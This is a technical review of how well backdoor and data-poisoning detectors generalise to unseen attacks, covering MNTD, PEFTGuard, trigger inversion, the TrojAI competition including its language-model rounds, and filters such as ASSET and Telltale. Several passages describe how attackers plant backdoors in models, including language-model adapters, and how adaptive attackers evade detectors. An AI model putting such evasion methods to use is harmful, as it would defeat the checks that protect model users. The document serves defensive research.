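The third row covers two attacks. In one, the attacker takes a finished model, computes a trigger that affects it strongly, and retrains the model on reconstructed inputs. In the other, the backdoor stays dormant until a user adapts the model to their own task. The dormant attack is an especially good test because it appeared after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD, so they can't have designed the scanner around it.

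The architecture results are less precise than the others because each comes from 16 clean and 16 backdoored models. With samples that small, chance alone could easily move an AUC by seven percentage points.

None of the triggers in these tests warps the image or changes from one input to the next, and MNTD was trained only on attacks with poisoning rates of 5% or more. The results are good evidence that MNTD can detect new fixed patterns, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of trigger or lower poisoning rates.

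To evade the basic version of MNTD, an attacker with full knowledge adds the detector's suspicion score to the training loss. The resulting models kept almost all of their accuracy and attack success. In the randomised version, the scoring network's parameters are fixed at random values, and the defender tunes only the queries. The attacker can then train only against their own copy of the detector, which has different random values. The detector's AUC in this setting averaged 89% over nine tests.

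This attacker has to control the whole training process. Someone who can only add examples to a dataset can't steer the finished model in this way.

### Other researchers' tests of MNTD

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ArcGen*, found that MNTD did much worse on new architectures. They trained it on three architectures and tested it on three others. For traffic-sign models with small-patch triggers, its AUC was 86.8% to 96.8% on the familiar architectures and 51.7% to 56.8% on the new ones, which is close to guessing. Xu and colleagues had trained on five architectures, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Yang and colleagues found that training on more architectures generally helped, though not in every case.

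The paper's own scanner, ArcGen, has extra layers trained to remove differences between architectures from the models' outputs. On the same three new architectures, its AUC was 94.4%, 84.0% and 61.8%.

One of their experiments makes it possible to separate the effect of a new attack from the effect of a new architecture. The attack, called SIG, lays wavy stripes over the whole image, and no scanner had seen it in training. The table compares MNTD's AUC on SIG with its AUC on an ordinary whole-image pattern, using handwritten-digit models:

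| Architecture | Ordinary pattern | Unseen stripes |
|---|---|---|
| SENet18 (familiar) | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet18 (familiar) | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| MobileNetV2 (new) | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| ShuffleNetV2 (new) | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 (new) | 82.2% | 82.0% |

The new attack made almost no difference, while the new architectures lowered the AUC by 10 to 29 points. But the change of attack was mild, because the new attack's stripes are another fixed pattern and MNTD's training triggers already included random patterns over the whole image.

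*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of eight attacks, including some that warp the image or reduce its colours. Half of the test models were clean, so guessing would be 50% accurate. MNTD's accuracy was 58.1% when the backdoors had a single target label and 23.8% when the target depended on the original class.

The 23.8% is hard to interpret because a scanner with no useful information should score about 50%. Reversing all of MNTD's verdicts here would have made them right 76% of the time. Xu and colleagues had measured an AUC of at least 98.6% for a labelling rule of the same type. Several other scanners also scored far below 50% in this part of the comparison, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered their scores. The 58.1% is more plausible, but it too comes from a comparison in which most existing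 scanners did badly.

Mirzaei and colleagues propose TRODO, a scanner that doesn't learn from attacks. It takes images that belong to none of the model's classes and alters them slightly to make the model more confident about them. Confidence should rise more in a backdoored model than in a clean one, because learning a trigger distorts the boundaries between classes. TRODO's accuracy was 90.7% for single-target backdoors and 87.5% for the others. On models from the TrojAI competition, it ranged from 61.3% to 86.2%.

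Even a scanner like this may depend on known attacks through its settings. TRODO uses a confidence level of 0.5 to decide how far to alter the images. Mirzaei and colleagues tried seven levels, and 0.5 gave the best result on four of five datasets. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 91.2% at 0.5 and 74.8% at 0.3. If they chose the level because of results like these, TRODO was tuned partly on the eight attacks.

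### Leaving out whole kinds of trigger

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector on entire kinds of text trigger left out of its training. The detector scans adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share online to adapt a language model to a task. It is a meta-classifier that takes an adapter's weights as input, so it doesn't need to query the model.

They trained adapters to sort news articles by topic and planted backdoors with four kinds of trigger: a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. They then trained the scanner on one kind and tested it on all four. The table gives its accuracy, with the AUC in brackets:

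| Trigger in training | Tested on sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on structure | Tested on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% (99.6%) | 54.3% (85.1%) | 54.3% (89.2%) | 64.3% (96.5%) |
| Rare word | 50.0% (67.0%) | 100% (100%) | 50.0% (72.2%) | 50.0% (66.2%) |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% (84.5%) | 56.7% (82.8%) | 99.3% (99.8%) | 95.3% (98.6%) |
| Biblical style | 50.0% (71.8%) | 50.0% (79.5%) | 50.0% (84.9%) | 100% (100%) |

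The scanner caught every kind of trigger almost perfectly after training on it, so it missed the other kinds because they were unfamiliar, not because those backdoors are inherently undetectable. Kaneko similarly found that a defender given 10,000 labelled examples could learn to recognise the triggers themselves about as accurately as the attacked model did, whether the triggers used sentence structure, style or word statistics.

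Only one of the 12 transfers to a new kind of trigger worked well, the one from sentence-structure triggers to style triggers. The transfer from style to sentence structure didn't work. In six of the 12, accuracy was exactly 50%, which is what a scanner scores if it labels every adapter the same way.

The AUC was always higher than the accuracy, sometimes by more than 30 points. The scanner often ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. A defender might recover some of the lost accuracy by setting the threshold from clean adapters alone.

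Training on three kinds of trigger and testing on the fourth gave much better results than training on one. Accuracy was 95% on style, 93% on fixed sentences, 91% on sentence structure and 90% on rare words. For fixed sentences, the best result after training on a single other kind had been 61.3%. However, Sun and colleagues also changed the training method. They added an objective that pulls models of the same class together and pushes clean and backdoored ones apart, and they averaged the weights of three classifiers. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training on more kinds of trigger.

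The four attacks also had a lot in common apart from their triggers, including the news dataset, a poisoning rate of 5% and the target label. Another test, on a different dataset, kept the attack the same and changed the method for training the adapters. With three alternative methods, the scanner's accuracy stayed at 99% or more. With a fourth, called AdaLoRA, accuracy fell to 50% and the AUC to zero, meaning the scanner scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

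### When only the combination is new

Some claims about detecting unseen attacks rest on a much smaller difference between training and testing. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which also scans adapters, tests on adapters from the same benchmark as the training ones, but with different random seeds. This checks whether the scanner has memorised individual adapters, but not whether it catches a new kind of attack.

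*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger–Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) describes DBOM, a dataset filter that can detect "unseen backdoor-object configurations". DBOM uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, and learns to represent the trigger in an image separately from the object. If the training images include stop signs with a square patch and also yield signs, DBOM should recognise a yield sign with a square patch.

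DBOM identified over 98% of the triggers in tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but all six triggers had appeared in its training, and only their pairings with particular objects were new. Stein and colleagues state that DBOM needs a library of known triggers, and leave discovering entirely new ones to future work. When a new trigger turns up, the defender has to retrain parts of DBOM on examples of it.

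DBOM could still be useful against known triggers on unfamiliar objects. It also checks each image separately, so, unlike spectral signatures, it doesn't need the poison to make up a noticeable share of a class. On traffic signs, it found more than 97% of the poisoned images at all three poisoning rates tested, from 5% to 15%.

### How trigger inversion can miss a known trigger

A scanner that uses trigger inversion isn't trained on example attacks. For text, it searches among embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words, because words themselves can't be adjusted gradually. At each step, it makes the small change to the numbers that it calculates would most reduce the loss. At the end, it looks for real words with embeddings close to the result.

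A search for a trigger can fail because it never reaches the trigger or because it reaches the trigger without recognising it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned language models, distinguishes between these failures. It ranked a list of candidate strings that included the real trigger by attack success rate, and the trigger came first wherever the backdoor worked. But three search methods that start without such a list never found the trigger. They found strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

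Yan and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause both kinds of failure without inventing a new trigger. They tested two trigger-inversion scanners, PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier that had won an earlier competition. The meta-classifier uses simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the largest value, and is trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored. On standard models from the TrojAI competition, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoors, and DBS and the meta-classifier each caught 69%.

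The researchers then made their own backdoored models for two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. They used a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and trained the models at three intensities:

- Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%.
- Light training used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. It stopped at the same success rate.
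- Heavy training used a poisoning rate of 3% and five times the learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

All the backdoors worked, with average attack success rates of at least 74% and accuracy on ordinary text between 91% and 95%.

Light and heavy training each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 comparisons. The count alone is weak evidence, since 18 coin tosses give 12 or more heads about 12% of the time. But in some comparisons the detection rate could hardly fall, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models. Some of the falls were also very large, including the meta-classifier's drop from 100% to zero on hate speech.

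Yan and colleagues looked for the causes in models with the sentence trigger. After heavy training, the model responded to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar inputs. The loss was almost flat over a large area around the trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. Light training left a slope, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A scanner that found the trigger would probably have rejected it as too weak.

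The figure of 5.0 is doubtful because it is hard to reconcile with the attack's success. In a task with two labels, the loss is below 0.7 on any input where the attack works. If it works on 70% of inputs, the loss on the rest would have to average at least 15 for the overall average to be 5.0, which would require the model to be almost completely certain of the correct label on those inputs. The two measurements may come from different conditions, and the explanation could still be right.

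The meta-classifier failed for another reason. Heavy training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so their statistics no longer resembled those of any backdoored model in the training set. Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities, but they didn't test this, so it is unclear how much it would help.

The study covers one language model, RoBERTa-base, and attacks that cause a wrong classification. For its main experiment, it reports only the share of backdoored models that the scanners caught, not the false positive rates.

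Image scanners have similar trouble with weaker backdoors. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, the scanner UNICORN had a published detection rate of 95% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but 54% at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, the rates were 100% and 72%. The figures for the two poisoning rates come from different studies, so other differences between the tests may have contributed to the drop.

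### Why the results disagree

Training a detector on varied examples helps mainly with the features that vary. MNTD was trained on thousands of random triggers and did well on stripe and heart triggers. Its output also depends on the network's architecture, and training on three architectures gave it little basis for classifying networks with a fourth. The meta-classifier in Yan and colleagues' study was trained on models with many different trigger phrases, but those models had all been produced with a narrow range of ordinary training settings. Changing those settings was enough to defeat it, even though it had been trained on the same type of trigger.

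The studies also disagree partly because they use different measures. Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report the AUC, while Yan and colleagues and Mirzaei and colleagues report accuracy, the share of verdicts that were correct. Sun and colleagues report both, and when their scanner transfers from fixed sentences to biblical style, its AUC is excellent (96.5%) but its accuracy is poor (64.3%).

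The testers also had different aims. Xu and colleagues were testing their own scanner, and they chose which attacks to hold back. Yan and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and chose training settings they expected to make detection harder. MNTD's poor results on new architectures and on the eight attacks come from researchers who were presenting a competing scanner and had less reason to make an older one perform well. A fairer test would have an independent organiser choose the attacks and let each scanner's developers prepare their own entry.

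## A government competition that ran detectors on data they were not built for

In IARPA's TrojAI competition, independent evaluators trained the models, kept the test models secret and ran the teams' detectors themselves. The detectors scanned trained models rather than filtering datasets. Several teams built scanners that did well on secret models of the kind they had prepared for. Most of these scanners did much worse on models from other rounds, and none did well on models from a later round that its designers hadn't seen.

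### How the competition worked

IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more types of AI and ways to remove backdoors. IARPA's fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) gives the aim as detecting attacks in a completed AI system, if possible before anyone deploys it. Four teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton, built the detectors, and outsiders could also enter the competition. The US standards agency NIST ran the tests with several other laboratories.

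The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used text, object detection, malware detection, game-playing agents and, in 2024, large language models. The evaluators trained 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a backdoor created by adding a few stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, labelled "speed limit sign". In the image rounds, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon or a photo filter, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture. Some backdoors worked only on one class of sign, or only if the polygon was in the right place or had the right colour.

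The evaluators divided each round's models into three sets: published training models, secret test models used for the leaderboard, and secret holdout models kept mainly as a check. The image round of February 2021 had 1,007 training models, 288 test models and 288 holdout models. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours as a sealed software package. NIST ran it on machines without network access, so nobody on the team could examine the test models by hand.

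### The cross-entropy scale

For each model, a detector reported a probability $p$ that the model had a backdoor. The early rounds scored these probabilities by average cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a backdoored model and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a clean one, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69. The early target was 0.345, which a detector would reach by always giving the right answer a probability of about 71%. In the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, the best entries scored 0.324, 0.300 and 0.322 on test models from the same round.

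Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored produces a loss of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9. Teams learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. In a later round, one team's entry gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92, and had the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, with an AUC of 95.8%. Another entry from the same team separated the models better, with an AUC of 99.2%, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

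### Running detectors on other rounds

The evaluators took the detectors from those three image rounds, numbered 2, 3 and 4, and ran them on the models from all three. Many teams did badly even on their own round. Reese and colleagues describe how the better ones did:

| Detectors built for | Team | On their own round | On the other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Slight transfer to round 3, poor on round 4 |
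| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Slight transfer to rounds 3 and 4 |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Good | Poor on rounds 2 and 4 |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Several good on round 2, none on round 4 |
| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Poor on rounds 2 and 3 |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Some good on round 2 and reasonable on round 3 |

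The evaluators had expected transfer to improve as teams saw more types of model. They count Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's progress as a success for the programme because its later detectors worked on a wider range of rounds. But all of that progress was on earlier rounds, whose training models were already public, so the later detectors may just have had more examples to learn from.

Running a detector on a later round is a better test of whether it catches unseen attacks. None of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors from rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4, and the other teams' detectors transferred only slightly or poorly.

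The evaluators compared whole rounds, so their comparison doesn't show whether new triggers or new training methods caused the drop. Cross-entropy alone also can't show whether a detector stopped recognising backdoors or still ranked most backdoored models above clean ones but gave badly calibrated probabilities. The latter happened when Sun and colleagues tested their scanner on new kinds of text trigger.

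The evaluators also tried to run older detectors on the September 2022 image round, which would have tested them over a longer gap. But the detectors couldn't load the newer models because the software library they relied on had changed.

### Did the detectors memorise their training models?

A detector can also fail on new models of a familiar kind if it has memorised the models it trained on. The evaluators checked for this by running the round 4 detectors on that round's training, test and holdout models. Much better results on the training models would suggest memorisation. Much better results on the test models than on the holdout models would suggest that a team had tuned its detector to the test set using its scores from repeated leaderboard submissions.

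Memorisation was common. The second, third and fourth entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on both secret sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the secret sets, and beat the target. TrinitySRITrojAI's last entry showed a similar change from its earlier ones. The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, since results there weren't significantly better than on the holdout models.

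Keeping the data secret therefore seems to have worked. But the training, test and holdout models in a round all came from the same design, so good holdout results don't show that a detector can handle a new kind of attack. TrinitySRITrojAI's round 4 detectors did well on that round's secret models but transferred poorly to rounds 2 and 3.

Combining detectors from several teams helped within a round. For round 3, the evaluators combined 17 detectors from three teams by training many decision trees on their outputs. This combination scored 0.148 on the holdout models, and combinations of a single team's detectors scored at least 0.08 worse. With another method of combining detectors, cross-entropy changed by an average of 60% between test and holdout models over several rounds, compared with 13% for the best individual detectors. Both methods were trained on labelled models from the same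 round they were tested on, so neither result shows that a combination would catch unseen attacks.

### Which models were harder to judge

Reese and colleagues also looked for properties of a model that made detectors more likely to misjudge it. For each of the better detectors, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge it correctly. Familiar architectures and datasets usually made little difference, while training settings, the number of classes and the type of trigger often mattered more. The table gives some of the larger differences in accuracy:

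| Round | Easier to judge | Harder to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, September 2021 | Single-word trigger: 90.9% | Phrase trigger: 76.7% |
| Text summarisation, January 2022 | Models without one type of phrase trigger: 85.9% | Models with it: 32.1% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Fewer than four passes through the data: 94.1% | Four or more: 74.5% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | More than 15 classes: 86.9% | Fewer than 15 classes: 76.2% |
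| Question answering, August 2023 | MobileBERT architecture: 93.8% | Tiny RoBERTa architecture: 74.1% |

The summarisation result shows that a detector can do well on average across a round and still miss most backdoors of one type, even when the teams had training models for that round.

Results were more encouraging for photo filters, which cover the whole image and so break the common assumption that triggers are small. In September 2022, detectors were more than 20% less accurate on backdoored models without a filter trigger than on those with one. Teams had usually found the filters with surrogate models instead. Designers who have examples of a trigger that defeats one method may be able to switch to another.

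Other patterns changed from round to round. Models with low accuracy were harder to judge in February 2021, but models with high accuracy were harder in September 2022. The evidence on the amount of poison is also inconsistent. For the February 2021 round, the final report's discussion says that detection became harder as the trigger appeared in more of the training data, but its list of conclusions says the opposite. Models with more poisoned examples were harder to judge in question answering, while those with fewer were harder in a round on network traffic, though the network traffic result rests on only 72 verdicts.

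For the February 2021 round, the evaluators estimate that the properties they considered could combine in about 900 million ways, and they had around 300 models, so they could study only a tiny fraction of the combinations. The differences are also correlations, so a property linked to poor detection may not cause it.

### From images to language

Each detector was built for one type of data and task, so the evaluators couldn't run an image detector on a text model. Only the general technique could be reused. Methods that look for statistical oddities in a model's weights worked best on small models and were much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion remained more effective as models grew, but it needed far more computation.

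In the language-model round of April 2024, detectors from four teams achieved a perfect AUC on the 12 test models. The backdoors were easy to find because their triggers were fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given the first word completed the rest.

The evaluators then developed backdoors that changed the meaning of a response instead of inserting a fixed phrase. One made the model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. In the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions, the detectors had AUCs below 60% and cross-entropies above 1.0, which is worse than the cross-entropy from answering 0.5 every time. The two rounds differed in other ways, so the new kind of backdoor may not account for the whole drop. Still, the perfect scores in April poorly predicted how detectors would do on other language models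 six months later.

### Backdoors that often fail to work

The evaluators normally used only models whose backdoors worked reliably. The dataset page *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes a collection of leftover models, some of which missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. Reese and colleagues used leftover models from two rounds to test whether detectors could find weaker backdoors. An attacker might accept a low success rate if many people use the model or there are many chances to present the trigger.

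For question answering, the evaluators used models that still did well on ordinary questions. They measured attack success by an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger, while the leftovers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors' AUC fell surprisingly little on the leftovers, by a median of less than five percentage points.

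The result for large language models was much worse. Every trigger in the official models had an attack success rate above 95%. The evaluators took the four detectors that had scored perfectly on those models and tested them on 12 leftover models with lower attack success rates. The results varied widely, and in the worst case detection was close to guessing.

The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 12 leftover models. Both sets of leftover models also came from attempts to plant strong backdoors that didn't fully succeed. An attacker who wanted a weak backdoor could design it to be hard to detect, so detectors may do worse against such backdoors than the small drop in question answering suggests.

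### Natural trojans

A model that nobody has attacked can still have weaknesses that work like backdoors, such as a tendency to label anything with antlers as "deer". Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans", or natural vulnerabilities if nobody has exploited them. They can cause false positives, because a scanner that searches for a trigger may find an input change that works as one in a clean model.

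The evaluators looked for such cases by counting the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged. They found 22 among 216 clean models in the summarisation round, but only one among 108 in the image round of September 2022. In some rounds, the wrongly flagged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs.

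The highest count, 36 of 252, came from the text round of March 2021. This figure is doubtful because the report says elsewhere that some of that round's supposedly clean models were poisoned. Some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct.

The evaluators then searched the September 2022 image models for small patches that would cause consistent mistakes. After they set aside patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. The remaining patches, which exploited natural weaknesses, were less reliable than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the competition's scores.

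However, this round was poorly suited to finding a link with false positives, because most detectors had wrongly flagged only one clean model. The difference in reliability is also less useful against an attacker who accepts a low success rate. If a planted backdoor works only a third of the time, a scanner may be unable to distinguish it from a natural weakness of similar strength. A defender who makes the scanner more sensitive to catch unfamiliar backdoors may then get more false alarms.

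### What the organisers controlled

Keeping the test data secret prevented some kinds of tuning, but teams were still familiar with the kind of attack they faced. They knew the general form of each round and had training models from it, so they could build a detector for that kind of backdoor. The organisers provided fewer training models in later rounds, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage more general methods.

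The organisers also chose the attacks. The text triggers were words and short phrases, and no round altered a whole text the way a filter alters a whole photo. The image rounds used dirty-label attacks. Some of the security rounds used clean-label attacks, and detectors had mixed results on them. In a round on Android apps, 20 detectors had an average AUC of 94.8%. In a round on network traffic, the evaluators had to lower their usual standard to find any detectors worth analysing, and the three they chose, all from one team, averaged 81.4%.

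Some of the organisers' choices probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. They tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that backdoors would stand out from ordinary errors. A model downloaded from the internet may have many more natural weaknesses. Reese and colleagues also say that the programme did only limited work on advanced attacks, and they leave to future research defences against triggers that adapt to the detector.

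## Tests on image poisoning with correct labels

Tests of dataset filters show better than the TrojAI competition how detectors handle poisoned images with correct labels, because the competition's image rounds used dirty-label attacks. Filters whose designers hadn't prepared for clean-label backdoors often caught the simpler ones. But they missed nearly all the poison from Narcissus, an attack that needs to poison only 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Two newer filters caught most of it, but their designers had already been able to study the attack.

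### What a correct label hides

If an attacker puts a trigger on pictures of cars and labels them "cat", the pictures differ from the rest of the "cat" class because they contain the trigger and because they show cars. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters real pictures of cats, so the second difference disappears, and a filter that compares feature vectors may have a much smaller shift to detect.

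Correct labels also make the attacker's task harder. A network can recognise the altered cats by their cat features, so it has little reason to learn the trigger. Clean-label backdoors get around this in several ways:

- A label-consistent attack adds noise that makes the natural features harder for the network to use, so a simple trigger becomes the easier clue.
- A hidden-trigger attack keeps the trigger out of the training images. It alters pictures of the target class so that they resemble triggered pictures of another class in feature space, and the trigger itself appears only when the model is in use. Sleeper Agent is a version for networks trained from scratch.
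- Narcissus adds a faint pattern that the attacker has optimised to act like a strong natural feature of the target class.

Some clean-label attacks are triggerless, meaning they involve no backdoor. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that the trained model gets one chosen input wrong, such as a particular unaltered photo. The model has no trigger to learn, so a filter's success against clean-label backdoors is weak evidence that it would catch triggerless poison. None of the comparisons below includes a triggerless attack. Han and colleagues got good results on one, but they relied on a sample of confirmed poison.

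### How older filters did

*ASSET* compares seven older filters with its own on CIFAR-10. They include spectral signatures, its refinement SPECTRE, activation clustering, Beatrix, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), and STRIP. Beatrix records which features tend to be active together in clean images of each class, and flags images with a different pattern. ABL flags the images that a network learns fastest. STRIP flags images whose prediction stays the same even after large changes to the image.

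The seventh, confusion training, adds clean images with random labels to the suspect data and trains a network on the mixture. The random labels stop the network from learning what cats or cars look like. It can still learn a trigger, so the images it still fits are suspicious.

The table shows the share of poisoned images that each filter caught, with the false positive rate in brackets. The last column comes from a separate test with BadNets, a dirty-label attack that uses a fixed patch, at the same poisoning rate as Narcissus.

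| Filter | Label-consistent, 500 images | Sleeper Agent, 500 images | Narcissus, 25 images | BadNets, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 80.2% (0.7%) | 87.6% (0.6%) | 0% (0.1%) | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 99.8% (0.5%) | 99.4% (0.5%) | 0% (0.1%) | 8% |
| Beatrix | 91.2% (0.3%) | 69.8% (1.6%) | 12% (2.0%) | 48% |
| Activation clustering | 91.2% (0.4%) | 75.6% (21.5%) | 0% (34.3%) | 12% |
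| ABL | 87.2% (0.6%) | 73.4% (0.8%) | 0% (0.1%) | 72% |
| STRIP | 100% (0.9%) | 63.4% (1.2%) | 0% (0.1%) | 24% |
| Confusion training | 100% (9.0%) | 95.2% (5.4%) | 0% (5.5%) | 96% |
| ASSET | 96.2% (0.8%) | 96.6% (0.4%) | 92.0% (0.3%) | 100% |

Correct labels alone didn't hide the poison from the seven older filters, which on average caught 93% of the label-consistent poison and 81% of the Sleeper Agent poison. They caught 84% of BadNets poison when it made up 5% of the data, but only 32% of the poison from WaNet, a dirty-label attack that warps images slightly. Spectral signatures and activation clustering date from 2018, before the papers describing the two clean-label attacks came out in 2019 and 2021, so these two filters caught attacks that their designers hadn't seen.

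Removing most of the poisoned images was often enough to stop the attack. Spectral signatures left about 99 of the 500 label-consistent poisoned images in the data, and the attack success rate after retraining was 10.6%, compared with 100% without a filter. The rate given for SPECTRE is 100%, which is probably a mistake, because SPECTRE missed only one poisoned image.

Narcissus was much harder to detect. Activation clustering flagged 34% of the clean images but none of the 25 poisoned ones. Flagging 34% of the images at random would have caught eight or nine.

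Narcissus is hard to detect partly because it works with so few images. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE, activation clustering and STRIP also missed most of the 25 BadNets images, so their failure on Narcissus is weak evidence that correct labels make poisoning harder to detect. The comparison is more informative for the other three detectors. Confusion training caught 24 of the 25 BadNets images and none from Narcissus, ABL caught 18 and none, and Beatrix caught 12 and three.

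Confusion training fails because the Narcissus pattern is closely tied to the real features of the target class, so random labels that stop the network from learning those features also stop it from learning the pattern. ABL assumes that a network learns poisoned images quickly. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues found the opposite for Narcissus, whose images had a higher loss than clean ones throughout training.

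The results also depend on how the defender trains the model. Spectral signatures mostly failed against the hidden-trigger attack in a test by the attack's designers. *ASSET* tested the same attack on a pretrained network with only the last layer retrained. In that test, spectral signatures found 53.6% of the poisoned images, confusion training found 82.4%, and Beatrix found 89.6%.

### Two filters that catch Narcissus

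ASSET needs a small set of clean images, which don't have to have labels. It trains a detector network $f$ with two opposing aims:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{x\in D_b}\mathcal L\big(f(x|\theta)\big)-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathcal L\big(f(x|\theta)\big).$$

Here $D_b$ is the clean set, $D$ is the suspect dataset and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The loss $\mathcal L$ can be the variance of the network's outputs across the classes. The first term lowers the loss on clean images, and the second raises it on everything in the suspect dataset. For clean images in the suspect dataset, the two effects roughly cancel out. Only the second term acts on poisoned images, so their loss ends up high.

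When poison is rare, raising the loss acts almost entirely on clean images. ASSET therefore uses a second, smaller network to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. At a poisoning rate of 5%, this step increased the share of BadNets images it caught from 39.0% to 99.5%.

Gao and colleagues propose a filter called Telltale that doesn't need any clean images. It works in four steps:

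1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each image's loss after every pass through the data.
2. Discard the part of the record from before training levelled off, and compress the rest with a small neural network.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes how the loss fluctuates instead of how high it is at each point.
4. Group images with similar fluctuations and flag those that stand apart from the main group.

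Gao and colleagues tested three filters on Narcissus. Telltale caught 95.5% of the poison with a false positive rate of 0.6%, ASSET caught 90.7% with 1.5%, and confusion training caught 12.0% with 8.3%. There were only 25 poisoned images, each worth four percentage points, so the gap between Telltale and ASSET is about one image. They also state that Beatrix is ineffective against Narcissus. They didn't test this claim, but it agrees with the 12% reported in *ASSET*.

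Neither ASSET's nor Telltale's success against Narcissus shows that a filter can catch an unseen attack. Four of ASSET's five designers had also helped create Narcissus, and Telltale's designers studied how the loss behaves on Narcissus images before settling on their method. The results show that designers who know the attack can find the trace it leaves.

ASSET may also be hard to use when nobody has poisoned the data. When Gao and colleagues tested the filters on the original CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged 37.0% of the images, confusion training 6.6% and Telltale 1.2%. They were presenting a competing filter, but *ASSET* doesn't report a test on clean data that would contradict their result. ASSET also needs a reliable clean set. When ten of the set's 1,000 images contained the trigger, ASSET's true positive rate on BadNets fell to 0.2%.

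*ASSET* also describes an attacker who knows everything about the filter and adjusts each poisoned image to lower the score the filter gives it. Detection of Narcissus then fell from 92% to 36%, and detection of the label-consistent attack fell from 96% to 41%. But the adjustments interfered with the Narcissus pattern, so its success rate without a filter fell from 99.7% to 25.3%. With the filter, it was 5.5%. The label-consistent attack had a success rate of 95.6% without a filter and 20.3% with one. When the attacker didn't know which network architectures the defender used, ASSET caught at least 96% of the poison from each of the three clean-label attacks, though on Sleeper Agent it also flagged 47% of the clean images.

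Telltale hasn't had an equivalent test. Gao and colleagues tested it against an existing adaptive attack aimed at filters that look for separation in feature space, and it caught 95.3% of the poison. That attack uses some wrong labels and isn't designed to disguise how the loss fluctuates.

### Defences that work by ruining the model

A defence can also stop a backdoor without finding the poisoned images. Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences of various kinds against several attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, none worked well against Narcissus. Spectral signatures and an input-level detector called Scale-Up often kept the model accurate but left the attack success rate high.

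Two others, Metasift and AIBD, lowered the attack success rate, but accuracy on ordinary images fell below 10%. Both appear unsuited to CIFAR-100 with their default settings, because even on unpoisoned data average accuracy was 12.6% with Metasift and 3.6% with AIBD. A model that gets nearly everything wrong will rarely give the attacker's chosen answer, so the low attack success rates aren't evidence that either defence detected Narcissus. Trap and Replace, which changes how the model trains, gave the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and accuracy of about 53%.

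They also tried three model scanners on sets of ten poisoned models. The scanners detected the successful BadNets backdoors but missed the successful Narcissus ones.

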